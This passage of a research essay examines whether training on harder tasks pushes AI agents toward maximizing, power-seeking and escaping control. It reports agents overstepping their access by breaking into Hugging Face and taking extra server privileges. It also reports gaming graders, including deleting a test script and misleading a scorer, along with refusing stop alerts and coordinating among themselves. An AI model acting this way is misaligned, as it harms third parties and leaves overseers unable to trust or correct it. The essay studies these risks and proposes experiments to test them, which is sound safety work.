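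Steven Byrnes starts from training methods instead, in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), a dialogue with an imaginary optimist about superintelligent AI. An AI that could invent new fields of science must have some way of finding the right actions, and Byrnes thinks only two work in practice. Either the system imitates people, or it has desires about the future and searches for actions that fulfil them, which he calls consequentialism. Reinforcement learning and model-based planning both produce consequentialism, and he calls them "ruthless-ifiers" because they turn mild aims into harsh ones. For example, "it's bad to lie" becomes "it's bad to get caught lying", and "it's good if the human is happy" becomes a drive to maximize the probability that the human is happy, which might mean drugging the person by force.

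These examples combine two properties. A system is ruthless if it will use any available means, and insatiable if no result is ever enough. Reinforcement learning gives good grounds for expecting ruthlessness, because a grader that checks only the result gives an agent no reason to avoid bad methods, but it gives weaker grounds for expecting insatiability. A chess program like the one in Soares's argument is ruthless without being insatiable, and Byrnes is happy for ruthless systems to play chess and design chips. The goal in his example of the happy human can never be fully met because it is stated as a probability. The human is either happy or not, but an agent can always try to become a little surer of it. This is the same pressure as in the 95% and 99% example, with the same diminishing returns.

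Byrnes's main concern is a future kind of AI that resembles the brain, and he believes that today's language models get nearly all their ability from imitating text. He expects superintelligence to need consequentialism whether it grows out of language models or replaces them. He imagines millions of language models sealed in a box for thousands of years to build up science as humanity did. He argues that something would have to judge new ideas by their results and decide which to keep, or errors would pile up, and that the influence of human text would fade over the centuries.

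A commenter objects that reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of language-model training, so older evidence about where the models' abilities come from may not hold for long. The commenter also suggests that a system built on human imitation might become consequentialist while keeping human-like goals. If the commenter is right, harder tasks could make language models ruthless sooner than Byrnes expects, but the habits they learned from text might soften that ruthlessness.

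Text prediction and reinforcement learning treat the consequences of an action differently. When a model learns to predict text, training treats the earlier words as fixed, so it never pushes the model to choose a word because that word would make later ones easier to predict. Reinforcement learning gives an action credit for everything it leads to, up to the final reward. In a long episode, more of an action's value lies in its later effects, so a model trained mainly on long and varied jobs may develop a habit of judging actions by where they lead. That would push it strongly toward planning, and probably toward persistence. Whether it stops at a good enough result or keeps maximizing would still depend on how the developer scores its work.

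### Counting goals

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) presents a theorem that gives a reason to expect agents to seek power even if they are not maximizers. Seeking power here means moving to positions from which an agent could achieve a wide range of goals.

They illustrate it with the video game *Pac-Man*. The player can run into a ghost and die, or turn the other way and get a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. An agent that picks the highest-valued outcome dies under two of them and survives under four. Whenever death has the highest value, there are two ways to change that, by swapping its value with the cherry's or with the apple's.

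The theorem generalizes this count. Let A be one set of outcomes (here, death) and B another (the two fruits), and let θ now be the setting that determines what the agent aims for, such as the list of values. The agent's way of deciding is "retargetable" from A to B if there are n ways of rearranging θ that meet three conditions whenever the agent would choose A over B:

1. Each rearrangement makes the agent more likely to choose B than A.
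2. Each rearranged setting is one that the theory allows the agent to have.
3. Different rearrangements never produce the same setting, even from different starting points.

If these conditions hold, at least n times as many of the allowed rearrangements of any setting favour B as favour A. In the *Pac-Man* example, n is 2, but it can be far larger when survival or escape makes thousands of outcomes possible.

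Besides agents that choose the best outcome, the result covers agents that choose the worst, pick at random from the top few per cent, or accept anything above a threshold. Suppose an agent is satisfied with any value of at least 3 and chooses at random among the outcomes that qualify. When death has the value 0, the agent always survives. Under the other four orders, death and one fruit both qualify, so it survives half the time and is never more likely to die than to survive. Bounded planners can therefore also tend to keep their options open. The theorem gives us a reason to worry about agents that aren't maximizers, but not a reason to expect maximizers.

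To connect the theorem to training, Turner and Tadepalli treat the whole training process as something developers retarget by changing the reward function. Their example is *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game in which the player explores a temple and collects keys, swords and other items. DQN, an early algorithm, never learned to leave the first room, so no choice of reward for the items could make it fetch a sword from another room. A later algorithm, Go-Explore, explores much better, so a developer can probably change where it goes by changing the reward for each item. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more impressive algorithms will generally be more retargetable, and that sufficiently capable ones will train agents that seek power under most reward functions.

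That is relevant to the outer loop, because developers want training methods that work on a wide range of hard tasks. But the theorem counts possible reward functions, and developers don't pick theirs at random. Condition 2 matters most for the coding agent. If the agent can fully achieve every allowed goal inside a repository, no rearrangement produces a goal that requires outside resources, so the theorem doesn't imply that the agent will seek them. Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge that their results don't prove that we will build power-seeking AI. They exclude systems that nobody can retarget, and consider it less worrying if developers can retarget only individual actions and not final outcomes.

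Counting arguments also need a reason to think that the possibilities they count are relevant. *Two Tales of AI Takeover*, an essay on two well-known accounts of how AI systems might come to deceive people, illustrates this with a parody it credits to Quintin Pope. An image generator could secretly draw a llama in its early layers, delete it, and then draw what the user asked for. There are many possible llamas and only one direct way to draw the requested image, yet nobody expects image generators to do this. The number of possible long-term goals is similarly irrelevant unless there is an independent reason to think that training produces a long-term goal at all.

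### A goal for each task

Planners can also take their goals from their instructions. Soares argued that systems that succeed at long tasks must "want" things. One reply is that a system that can work out which action best achieves X can usually do the same for Y. Even if it adapts to every obstacle on the way to X, a user can change what it pursues by writing a different prompt. Arguments about AI risk depend on a stronger kind of wanting, one that people can't easily change or test. Defenders of Soares point out that nobody can plan a large project completely in advance, because surprises keep coming up. But a user can ask for the next action again after each surprise, and the system doesn't need a goal of its own to answer.

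The feedback could also come throughout a long project instead of at the end. A developer could have people rate each hour of a six-month project by how promising the work looks. An agent trained on these ratings might aim only for a good rating for the current hour. That would probably make it less dangerous, though it might also be worse at the job.

*Two Tales of AI Takeover* makes this objection precise by distinguishing two claims. The first is that in each episode the model pursues some outcome, which training on hard tasks gives good reason to believe. The second, which the stories of AI takeover require, is that the model pursues the same outcome in every episode. The essay describes an assistant that is asked on one occasion to make sure a user reaches a meeting next Thursday, and on another to investigate a scientific question. It plans both times, and for the meeting it even plans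 for events after the conversation ends, but it has no single outcome in mind across both tasks. The essay makes the same criticism of Barnett and Gillen, whose argument about hard research supports the first claim much better than the second.

It also disputes the idea that goals are limitless unless someone adds a limit. Baking bread, winning a chess match and scheduling appointments without conflicts all come with a built-in standard of success. If a model can learn such goals directly, it doesn't need to derive them from a larger goal. A larger goal wouldn't improve performance in training, and could reduce it by competing with the task.

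This is a strong reply to the claim that difficulty alone leads to maximizing, but a prompt can supply a limitless goal, such as "make as much money as you can", as easily as a bounded one. A capable planner might then behave like a maximizer until the task ends. A commenter on the essay suggests that the goal might outlast the task. A system that received an open-ended goal by accident could keep giving copies of itself the same instructions, or build another system that pursues the goal permanently. Goals in a prompt are easier to see and replace than goals in the weights, but only while people control the prompt.

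### After the last reward

An episode's reward depends only on events before the last score, so a one-month training task can't directly punish an agent for neglecting what happens a year later. By then, the developer has already updated the weights. If a goal that extends beyond the task makes the agent sacrifice any reward now, training pushes against that goal. If it never does, training again favors neither the bounded goal nor the limitless one.

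Training might still encourage longer-term goals indirectly. Carlsmith concludes in *Scheming AIs* that training models to pursue long-term goals makes goals that extend beyond the episode more likely, whether episodes are long or short. Short episodes can have this effect when developers reward progress toward something distant. The part of the report titled *Two concepts of an episode* gives the example of a company that rewards a model for actions that seem likely to increase long-term profit. The model could learn to want the short-term reward. But if the people assessing its actions are good enough at recognising what helps in the long run, the policy with the highest reward might actually optimize for long-term profit.

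This is a more plausible route to maximizing than training on longer bug fixes. Profit has no natural end point, and the company wants the model to care about a future that training never reaches. The developer has in effect rewarded the model for looking beyond the episode. A company that asks for a finished product by a certain date gives the model much less reason to do so.

A goal that extends beyond the episode could also exist before reinforcement learning begins. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward?* (2026) points out that people often write about an AI model as a single thing with one name. A model that has learned from this text might start out pursuing reward for every copy of itself, rather than only for the copy working on the current task. Such a goal could survive if training puts little or no pressure against it. In this case, harder tasks wouldn't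 create the goal, but they could make a model that already has it more capable.

### Power without a maximizer

Agents that never become maximizers could still be dangerous. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) consider whether highly capable AI with the wrong goals would try to take power from people. They call limitless goals such as "maximize pleasure" open-ended, and bounded ones such as "have fun tonight" closed-ended. They think open-ended goals are plausible because developers have strong incentives to build systems that pursue them.

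They also discuss an objection by Sharadin, who argues that extreme amounts of power generally don't help an agent achieve its goal much better than moderate amounts, and that trying to get them has downsides. They reply that power would be easy to acquire and very useful for an AI far more capable than people. Even if a more direct method worked better, the AI might be able to use that method and seek power as well. This reply seems persuasive for open-ended goals. For a closed-ended goal, it depends on how easy the power is to acquire. In the server example, a twenty-first server adds less than one in a million to the chance of success, so even a tiny drawback or risk would make adding it a bad choice.

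*Two Tales of AI Takeover* describes the missing step more generally. An agent with almost any goal has some reason to seek power or protect its goal, but it might have stronger reasons not to. A person who wants money has some reason to rob a badly guarded bank, but most people who want money don't. To predict that an agent will seek power, we need to know how its reason to do so compares with everything else it cares about, including any limits on how it should reach its goal.

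Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that an agent might not need to plan in order to seek power. Training keeps useful heuristics, and some of these may be habits of gaining power. For instance, if a coding agent often does better after obtaining administrator access, training could leave it with a habit of obtaining that access whenever it can, even on tasks where the access doesn't help. The agent would be gathering power without comparing possible futures or having a limitless goal. Such a habit would probably work less well than a plan in unfamiliar circumstances, because the agent might not recognise new kinds of opportunity. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also suggest that systems with closed-ended goals, or with varied heuristics and no overall goal, may be less drawn to extreme power-seeking, though they add that nobody has confirmed this in complex environments.

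A bounded goal can also give an agent a reason to escape control if escaping is the easiest way to achieve the goal. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026) argues that there is nothing inherently dangerous about an AI with an unintended preference that takes little to satisfy. The post compares such a preference to hunger, which evolution made very strong but which people can now satisfy at little cost. The danger comes when developers set things up so that the AI's best way to get what it wants is to get around their control. An agent asked to fix a bug might want only a passing grade, and nothing afterwards, but still break into the grader if the bug is hard enough and the grader is easy to reach.

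## What do current language models do as tasks get harder?

Most studies of how language models behave on hard tasks give harder tests to finished models. The argument about the outer loop concerns harder training, so these studies provide only indirect evidence about it. If a model overreaches on a difficult test, the cause might be difficult training, but it might also be confusion, a weak grader or something the model learned from text.

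Harder tests and harder training can have opposite effects on a model's behaviour. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long-running tasks, whose persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. The forum post *generichousewife b's Shortform* quotes a passage in which OpenAI reports that its models remembered instructions less well over long runs. After OpenAI trained the model to remember them, it behaved as intended for longer.

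### Do models fail the same way twice?

A maximizer with the wrong goal should fail in much the same way on every attempt, because it keeps steering toward the same outcome. A confused model should fail differently each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, turned this contrast into a measurement. They usually gave a model each question at least 30 times and split its average error into two parts:

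error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one. Variance is how widely the individual answers scatter around that average. The share of the total error that comes from scatter is the "error incoherence":

error incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance).

Take a multiple-choice question with four options, and measure error by squared distance. A model that picks the same wrong option every time has an error incoherence of 0. One that guesses at random has 0.5. One that is right 90% of the time and otherwise always picks the same wrong option has 0.9. (For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues mainly used another measure of distance, but squared distance gave similar results.)

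In tests of Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 models, all from 2025, errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This happened across all the tasks, which included science and general-knowledge questions, software bugs from SWE-bench, and questions about safety. When asked about being disconnected, for example, Sonnet 4 answered differently in nearly every sample.

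The effect of model size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were more consistent on easy general-knowledge questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, although the second trend was noisy. Telling models to reason longer slightly reduced incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers also reduced it, but an agent can't do this with irreversible actions, such as deleting a file.

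Hägele and colleagues also trained small transformers to imitate an optimizer, a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. The surface was

f(x) = ½(x − b)ᵀA(x − b),

where b is the lowest point and A makes the surface curve 50 times as sharply in one direction as in another. The transformers learned to predict the optimizer's next step from its current position. Each then started from new points and followed its own predictions. Larger transformers got closer to b, but their bias fell much faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that larger models learn the right objective faster than they learn to stay on course over many steps.

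This is some evidence against the idea that a model becomes an effective optimizer before it learns the right goal. But the transformers copied a single optimizer with a single correct target, so nothing in their training favored any other goal. Reinforcement learning on hard tasks, where many goals can earn the same reward, might give a different result.

### What error incoherence leaves out

In *Anthropic's Hot Mess paper overstates its case*, the forum writer RobertM objects to the paper's definition of error incoherence, which measures the share of a model's error that comes from variance rather than bias and ignores how large the error is. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would have an error incoherence of almost 1 but would nearly always achieve its aim. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question would be perfectly coherent. RobertM also argues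 that a large bias can reflect inability rather than the pursuit of some other goal, as with a small transformer that ends up far from the lowest point.

One of the paper's authors replied that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead. The authors also revised their blog post, but they still defend the main result. They argue that AI companies work hard to reduce their models' total error but make no meaningful effort to change its make-up. If that is right, the patterns in today's errors might continue in stronger models.

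For coding tasks, Hägele and colleagues record which unit tests each attempt passes. If a model passes a test with probability q, its average error on that test is 1 − q. The squared bias is (1 − q)² and the variance is q(1 − q), so the error incoherence, which is variance divided by error, is q. Oddly, a test that the model always fails counts as a perfectly coherent failure, even if 30 attempts contain 30 different mistakes. The trend on coding tasks therefore means that as tasks require more actions, a larger share of the failures falls on tests the model sometimes passes.

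These failures are also the easiest to remove by training, because GRPO learns from tasks with mixed results. Training on the same bugs would probably remove many of the inconsistent failures and leave the consistent ones, which would lower the error incoherence. We can't tell how much it would fall by measuring a finished model.

A model can make more mistakes without its errors becoming more incoherent. In the multiple-choice example, a model that goes from 90% correct to random guessing makes far more mistakes, but its error incoherence falls from 0.9 to 0.5. Hägele and colleagues could therefore have found that incoherence falls as tasks get harder. A commenter on RobertM's post calls their main result trivial because models make more mistakes on harder tasks and mistakes add variance, but that seems too quick.

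The cause of the trend is harder to establish, because models reason for longer on harder questions. To separate length from difficulty, Hägele and colleagues split the answers to each question into those with more reasoning than the median and those with less. The two groups were about equally accurate, but errors were much less consistent in the group with more reasoning. *Another short critique of the Anthropic Hot Mess paper* offers a different explanation. On many questions, a short argument can make only one or two answers look plausible, while a long argument can support several. The pattern could then come from the questions and have little to do with how coherent a model's reasoning is.

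The correlation is well supported, but it is only weak evidence about goals. Hägele and colleagues suggest that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of goals nobody trained for. They make an exception for goals that developers trained for by mistake. Their tasks had clear correct answers, so they had little reason to expect the grader to reward something other than what people wanted. Where such a mismatch exists, they expect it to account for most of the error in very capable models, because greater capability reduces other errors but not this one.

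### Long jobs on a simulated server

In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) tested directly for overreach by putting seven leading models in charge of a simulated Linux server. They gave each model a series of ten jobs, such as setting up a login service or creating a user account, with up to 25 turns per job. Anything beyond the access and resources that the job required could count as power-seeking. For example, a model might set up the login service correctly but also give itself permanent access.

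Each model went through the series 40 times, ten times under each of four conditions, for a total of 2,800 jobs. In two of the conditions, the instructions threatened to terminate the model if it passed fewer than 70% of the tests. In two, they warned that people would review its methods.

A language model acting as a judge flagged 51 of the 2,800 jobs for power-seeking. Human reviewers rejected 11, leaving 40 (1.4%). After correction for the judge's mistakes, rates for individual models ranged from 0% for Grok 4 Fast to 5.56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In a separate check, the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro to seek power, and the judge flagged every run. This suggests the judge can recognise obvious cases, though it might miss subtle ones.

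Azarm and colleagues measured difficulty by the number of turns a job took. The judge flagged 8.7% of jobs that took 16 to 20 turns and 1.0% of those that took five or fewer. Neither figure includes the correction. The link between turns and flags remained in a statistical model that adjusted for differences between jobs, so it isn't just a result of some jobs being both hard and tempting.

Some of the increase probably occurs because longer jobs have more turns in which a flag can occur. If a four-turn job has a 1.0% chance of a flag and every turn is equally risky, an 18-turn job has a 4.4% chance, about half of the observed 8.7%.

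The causation may also run the other way, because overreach can make a job longer. Gemini 2.5 Pro repeatedly finished its job and then started the next one in the queue, guessing the instructions from the job's name. This added turns and could also be flagged. Azarm and colleagues regard some of this behaviour as hallucination rather than strategy. Judging by the rates they report, about 24 of the 51 flags were for this model. Their correction lowers each model's rate by less than half a percentage point, which is too little to remove a problem concentrated in Gemini 2.5 Pro. Within models, the link between turns and power-seeking was significant for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 but not for Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 mini or Grok 4 Fast.

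Claude Opus 4.6 provides a better example of an agent going beyond its job for a reason. When the instructions included a threat of termination, it often checked its pass rate against the 70% threshold. If the rate was too low, it went back to repair jobs it had failed earlier, and said so openly. It did this extra work to avoid termination, but with a stated stopping point, so the goal looks more bounded than limitless. The threat didn't increase power-seeking overall. The judge flagged 1% of jobs with the threat alone, compared with 2% with neither the threat nor the warning.

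Resistance to being stopped would be a more worrying sign, since the maximizer argument predicts it. In some runs, a security alert told the model to abandon its job. GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs, and Opus 4.6 rejected 60–70% of the alerts, although they contained the correct code. Both models said they distrusted the alerts. Opus, for instance, treated them as forgeries because they arrived as user messages. An agent protecting its goal might also refuse, so the test doesn't distinguish caution about impostors from resistance to correction.

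The clearest lesson from *SysAdmin* may be that persistence contributes to cheating. On difficult jobs, Grok 4 Fast gave up after four or five turns. Azarm and colleagues report that it never cheated on the tests or even opened the test files, but it completed at most 43% of its jobs, while GPT-5.2 completed up to 75%. GPT-5.2 also cheated more. In one case, it struggled for 15 turns and then deleted the script that would have tested its work. Azarm and colleagues suggest that this kind of cheating requires ability, pressure to succeed and an unwillingness to accept failure.

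If they are right, rewarding models for completing hard tasks also rewards some of the conditions for cheating. Training would favour models that persist over those that give up. It would also favour any cheating the grader missed. This could happen even if the model's goal were only to pass.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running on a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, asks an agent to exploit a particular flaw in a program and submit a hidden piece of data as proof. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the incident involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI used only internally.

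METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research investigated the incident together and published their findings in August. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, gives a personal account in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately, but 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and 700 joined the attack. In less than a week, the agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on the main message board that the investigators studied.

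Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about the automatic scorer. Cotra had assumed that the agents wanted to steal the answers to their tasks, but they had already found a general method for working out the correct answer to any task in the test without solving it as intended. They expected the scorer to check how they had obtained their answers, so they started several projects to mislead it.

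Difficulty seems to have played a large part. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports, citing OpenAI, that 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from the hardest 22%. That makes a task in the hardest group about 47 times as likely to come up as one of the others. This link is much stronger than the one in *SysAdmin*, but it also comes from comparing easy and hard tests for models that OpenAI had already trained.

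The incident also shows a limit of the measurements by Hägele and colleagues, who treat each attempt as independent. Hundreds of agents that share a message board can adopt the same bad plan, so their failures may become more consistent even if each agent would have failed differently on its own. The attack doesn't refute the finding about isolated models, and it fits their exception for badly specified goals, since the agents were trying to satisfy a scorer rather than do what its designers intended.

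### Maximizing, gaming or persistence?

The best explanation of the agents' motive is that they were trying to game the grader. Fortune describes the conduct as an extended version of reward hacking, and Axios reports that OpenAI attributes the agents' actions to attempts to complete the tests. OpenAI has an interest in a mundane explanation, but the independent investigators' finding about the scorer also supports this one.

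The agents had the answers but didn't know what else the scorer would require, as in a task with a hidden pass mark. More information about the scorer, even from another company's systems, could therefore keep looking useful to an agent aiming only for one accepted answer.

Persistence partly explains how far the agents went. Some of their projects outlasted any one agent because later agents continued the work of earlier ones. But the agents also planned, considering what the scorer might check and looking for ways to mislead it.

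The agents' willingness to help one another is harder to explain. According to Cotra, agents often risked failing their own tasks so that the group could learn something, and several volunteers ended their runs early. Some worked to improve the group's abilities even when this didn't help with their own tasks. A classic reward-seeker, which Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* defines as an AI that wants high reward on the current episode, would have let others take the risks.

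The agents might have been pursuing success for every copy of the model. They might also have learned habits of teamwork from human text, or from training, since OpenAI lets models delegate work to other agents in a fraction of its samples. An open-ended aim of making the group more capable would come closest to maximizing, but the agents could also have valued the group's abilities only as a means of passing the test.

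The evidence of maximizing would be stronger if agents kept collecting access or computing power after they were confident that the scorer would accept their work. Cotra's account contains no clear case of this. She also says that the agents weren't trying very hard to be secretive or to play a long game. The incident shows skilled planning and great persistence in gaming a grader, but it doesn't establish that any agent had a goal without limit.

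That isn't very reassuring. Cotra considers the incident more than halfway from the reward hacks known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She bases this on its scale and the agents' cooperation, ambitious goals and deceptiveness. A group of agents with bounded goals could have all of these.

### The missing experiment

Nobody can tell from the attack alone how much of the behaviour came from training on hard tasks. The research model that drove the attack was trained in reinforcement learning runs that OpenAI began in May and June 2026. *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem* describes this model as highly capable and persistent but comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. If the research model was much more persistent than Sol, training is a more likely cause than size. But the two models may have differed in many other ways, and both were involved in the attack. The Decoder's *After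 Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to ask whether specific reinforcement learning runs reinforced the misbehaviour.

*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* trained language models in four games, each with a loophole, and the models often learned to exploit it without being told to. This shows that reinforcement learning can teach models to game a grader, but the study did not test the effect of task difficulty.

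To test the outer-loop argument directly, researchers would train copies of the same model on easier and harder tasks with equal computing power, then test every copy for overreach. None of the studies above does this. Researchers could use a task generator with adjustable difficulty, like the one Zeng and colleagues built. They should also vary the scoring separately. One pair of copies, one trained on easy tasks and the other on hard tasks, would earn a reward only for passing. A second pair, trained on the same tasks, would earn a higher reward for every improvement, such as a faster program.

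Comparing pass/fail scoring with open-ended scoring separates pressure to plan from pressure to maximize. If the full outer-loop argument is right, the copies trained on harder tasks should overreach more even with pass/fail scoring. If difficulty mainly favours planning and persistence, those copies should plan better and give up less often but still stop when the work is done, and overreach should rise mainly in the copies trained with open-ended scores. Another copy could train on tasks that are replaced with harder ones whenever it masters them, to test the effect of repeated replacement.

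Copies of a model trained with equal computing power can still have unequal opportunities to learn, because the pass rate affects the share of silent groups, in which every attempt passes or every attempt fails. Researchers can equalise that share at the start by choosing tasks with pass rates equally far above and below 50%. At 75% and 25%, for example, about 10% of groups of eight attempts are silent. Researchers would have to add new tasks to keep the pass rates near those levels as the copies improve. Longer tasks also use more computing power per attempt, so copies trained on them would get fewer attempts. Researchers could save each copy at several points during training, then compare the copies both at equal computing power and at an equal number of groups that aren't silent.

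The test for overreach should include jobs that every copy can finish easily. Otherwise a weaker copy might take desperate measures because it can't finish, and the researchers would mistake a lack of skill for a difference in goals. Some jobs should have a clear end point but make extra servers or access freely available. An agent that takes a few spare servers may just be careful, but caution doesn't easily explain taking hundreds. Every copy should have the same number of turns after finishing, so that none has more opportunities to overreach.

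Researchers would need separate tests for persistence and for gaming the grader. The tests in *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* could help measure persistence. One of them takes about ten steps, yet its results correlated strongly with those of many evaluations that take hundreds. To measure gaming, researchers could add very hard jobs in a sealed simulation, with a grader that the agent can tamper with. An agent that tampers with the grader but ignores free servers on the easy jobs would look more like the agents in the Hugging Face attack than like a maximizer.

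Overreach is so rare that researchers would need many test jobs to detect a change in its rate. If the rate were 1.4%, as in *SysAdmin*, they would need about 1,600 jobs for each kind of training to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling at the usual 5% significance level. They would also need to train several copies of the model on each set of tasks to average out chance differences from early in training. A small open model would cost less, but it might be too weak to overreach at all. In that case, only a large developer could run the experiment, using models like those that attacked Hugging Face.

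## How strongly do developers and markets select, and for what?

Nobody has run that experiment, but developers already make the kind of choices it would test. They choose which training tasks to keep and which models to release, and customers choose which models to pay for. People who worry about maximizers often call this "selection pressure", by analogy with natural selection. The phrase suggests a steady force toward one kind of system, but it doesn't specify how strong that force is or which traits it acts on.

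### Is "selection" the right word?

Critics of the phrase "selection pressure" say that it hides differences of mechanism. Reinforcement learning strengthens the computations that led to reward, natural selection changes how common genes are in a population, and a manager choosing between two models reads test results and decides. A lookup table is under just as much pressure to give the right outputs as a planner is, so the phrase can't be used to predict which of them training will produce. Evolution did produce people who plan for distant goals, but that would be good evidence about AI only if training built minds in a similar way, which is the point in dispute.

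The reply is that the content of training matters more than the analogy. If developers train a model on tasks that it can complete only by pursuing an outcome, pursuing outcomes is an obvious candidate for what it learns. At least one critic grants that heavy training on outcomes may well produce persistent goal-directed reasoning, though perhaps not the kind people expected. His strongest objection is to arguments that apply equally to a model that has only learned to predict text.

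"Selection" describes the outer loop better than the inner one, because in the outer loop people compare alternatives and keep some of them. The word does little harm if writers also state the options and how people choose among them.

### 144 bits

Information theory offers one way to measure the strength of these choices. Picking the best of N options conveys at most log₂ N bits. Suppose a developer tries 16 mixes of training tasks every month and keeps the one that produces the best model. Each choice conveys at most log₂ 16 = 4 bits, so over three years the choices convey at most

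36 × 4 = 144 bits.

They reach this maximum only if every mix is equally likely to win. If one mix wins half the time and the other 15 are equally likely to win the rest, a choice conveys about 2.95 bits on average, or 106 bits over three years.

The developer also has to divide those bits among everything it cares about. It may choose a mix because the resulting model writes better code or costs less to run, which may have nothing to do with whether the model has a limitless goal. If all 16 mixes produce bounded planners, picking the best one doesn't produce a maximizer.

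Even so, the choices have a much larger effect than 144 bits suggests, because each one redirects a great many weight updates. A pass/fail grade conveys up to one bit, so a run of 100 million attempts, like Reflection's, could supply up to 100 million bits if half of them passed. (At a pass rate of 98%, each grade conveys only about 0.14 bits.) The choice of task mix determines what all those grades reward. A Mercor dataset greatly improved GLM 4.7's legal work, yet picking it from 16 options would have conveyed at most four bits.

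Developers also write the options they choose from. A rubric with 50 criteria of 100 letters each contains about 5,000 bits of information, at roughly one bit per letter, a common estimate for English text. That is about 35 times as much as three years of monthly choices.

One measure of selection is how far each choice shifts a trait. If the scores of 16 candidate models follow a bell curve, the best will on average score 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. Choosing it will also shift any unmeasured trait that correlates with the score. If a tendency to exceed instructions has a correlation of 0.3 with the score, the winner will on average be about 0.53 standard deviations above the mean on that tendency. If there is no correlation, the tendency won't shift on average, however many candidates the developer compares.

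That correlation depends partly on how people score cheating. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes METR's attempt to estimate the length of coding task that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time. The estimate was about 11.3 hours when METR counted attempts that broke the rules as failures, and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considered neither figure robust. But a developer who ranked models by the second method instead of the first would give a large advantage to models that cheat.

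### Breeders can look ahead

Natural selection favours whatever reproduces successfully now, but developers can choose tasks that build abilities no model has yet, examine a model before they release it, and reject a successful model because of one bad trait. For example, OpenAI samples real conversations with a deployed model and has a new model respond instead. According to Transformer, this method showed that on about one in 400 coding tasks from OpenAI's employees, GPT-5.6 Sol did something that a reasonable user would strongly object to.

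For this reason, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano considers animal breeding a better analogy than natural selection. He thinks that if people had bred humans to be friendly and willing to accept correction, those humans would quite likely have both traits across the current range of human behaviour. If the smartest of them kept running the programme carefully, he thinks it might break down only at a level far beyond current human abilities. His conclusion is tentative, but much more hopeful than the comparison with evolution that MIRI's writers often make.

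A member of MIRI's staff, speaking for himself, replied with the example of a tiger's coat. Tigers are bright orange, but their prey can't easily tell orange from green, so the prey's eyesight shaped some features of the coat and left its colour, as people see it, free to vary. In the same way, developers may shape the behaviour they measure while other traits change unnoticed, and those traits may start to matter only in a new setting. Developers also begin with something much less familiar than a dog, and even dog breeders, who had a clear aim, produced pugs and bulldogs that have trouble breathing.

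A critic of this reply pointed out that neural networks tend to learn simple functions. If training rarely finds the many strange systems that could pass the same tests, their existence matters little. Developers can also give a network billions of examples of what it should do, which gives them far more control than a dog breeder has. The MIRI staff member agreed that the bias toward simplicity is real but thought it too weak to solve the problem. His better point may be that developers don't know which examples to supply.

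The coding agent might stay inside its repository in every test because it has learned to respect limits, or because it has never found anything useful outside. Both explanations fit the tests equally well, and the simpler one isn't obviously the one that would make the agent safer. Which one is true will affect the agent's behaviour once a task is hard enough for outside access to help, and developers who keep making tasks harder will eventually create such a task.

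### What customers pay for

Customers want finished work, but they also want it to be cheap, reliable and in the form they asked for. OpenAI's marketing for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, reflects all of these wants. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises better results with fewer output tokens. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that OpenAI claimed a higher score than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on one benchmark of professional work, at about 5% of the estimated cost per task. OpenAI also trained the model to follow the templates professionals supply.

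Some of the tests reward consistency directly. In one set of spreadsheet and report questions, the model answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts. If every question were equally hard and the attempts were independent, this would require 91% accuracy on each attempt. In a legal benchmark, a submission with one serious factual error, such as an invented citation, scores zero on the main measure, no matter how much extra work the model does elsewhere.

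Competition on cost per task puts some pressure against maximizing. An agent that keeps working after it has done what was asked uses more tokens without scoring higher, so it looks worse on this measure. But cost per task covers only the resources the customer pays for, so an agent that breaks into someone else's servers and uses them for free might even look cheaper.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argues that the market also rewards alignment, meaning that a system acts as its users intend. In ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), he predicts that users will reject misaligned systems and that liability for harm will make companies more careful. He says Meta delayed its Muse model by several months for extra safety and security checks. If so, Meta gave up months of sales for something other than capability. But this is his own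 account, and he gave it while arguing that companies already have good enough reasons to be careful.

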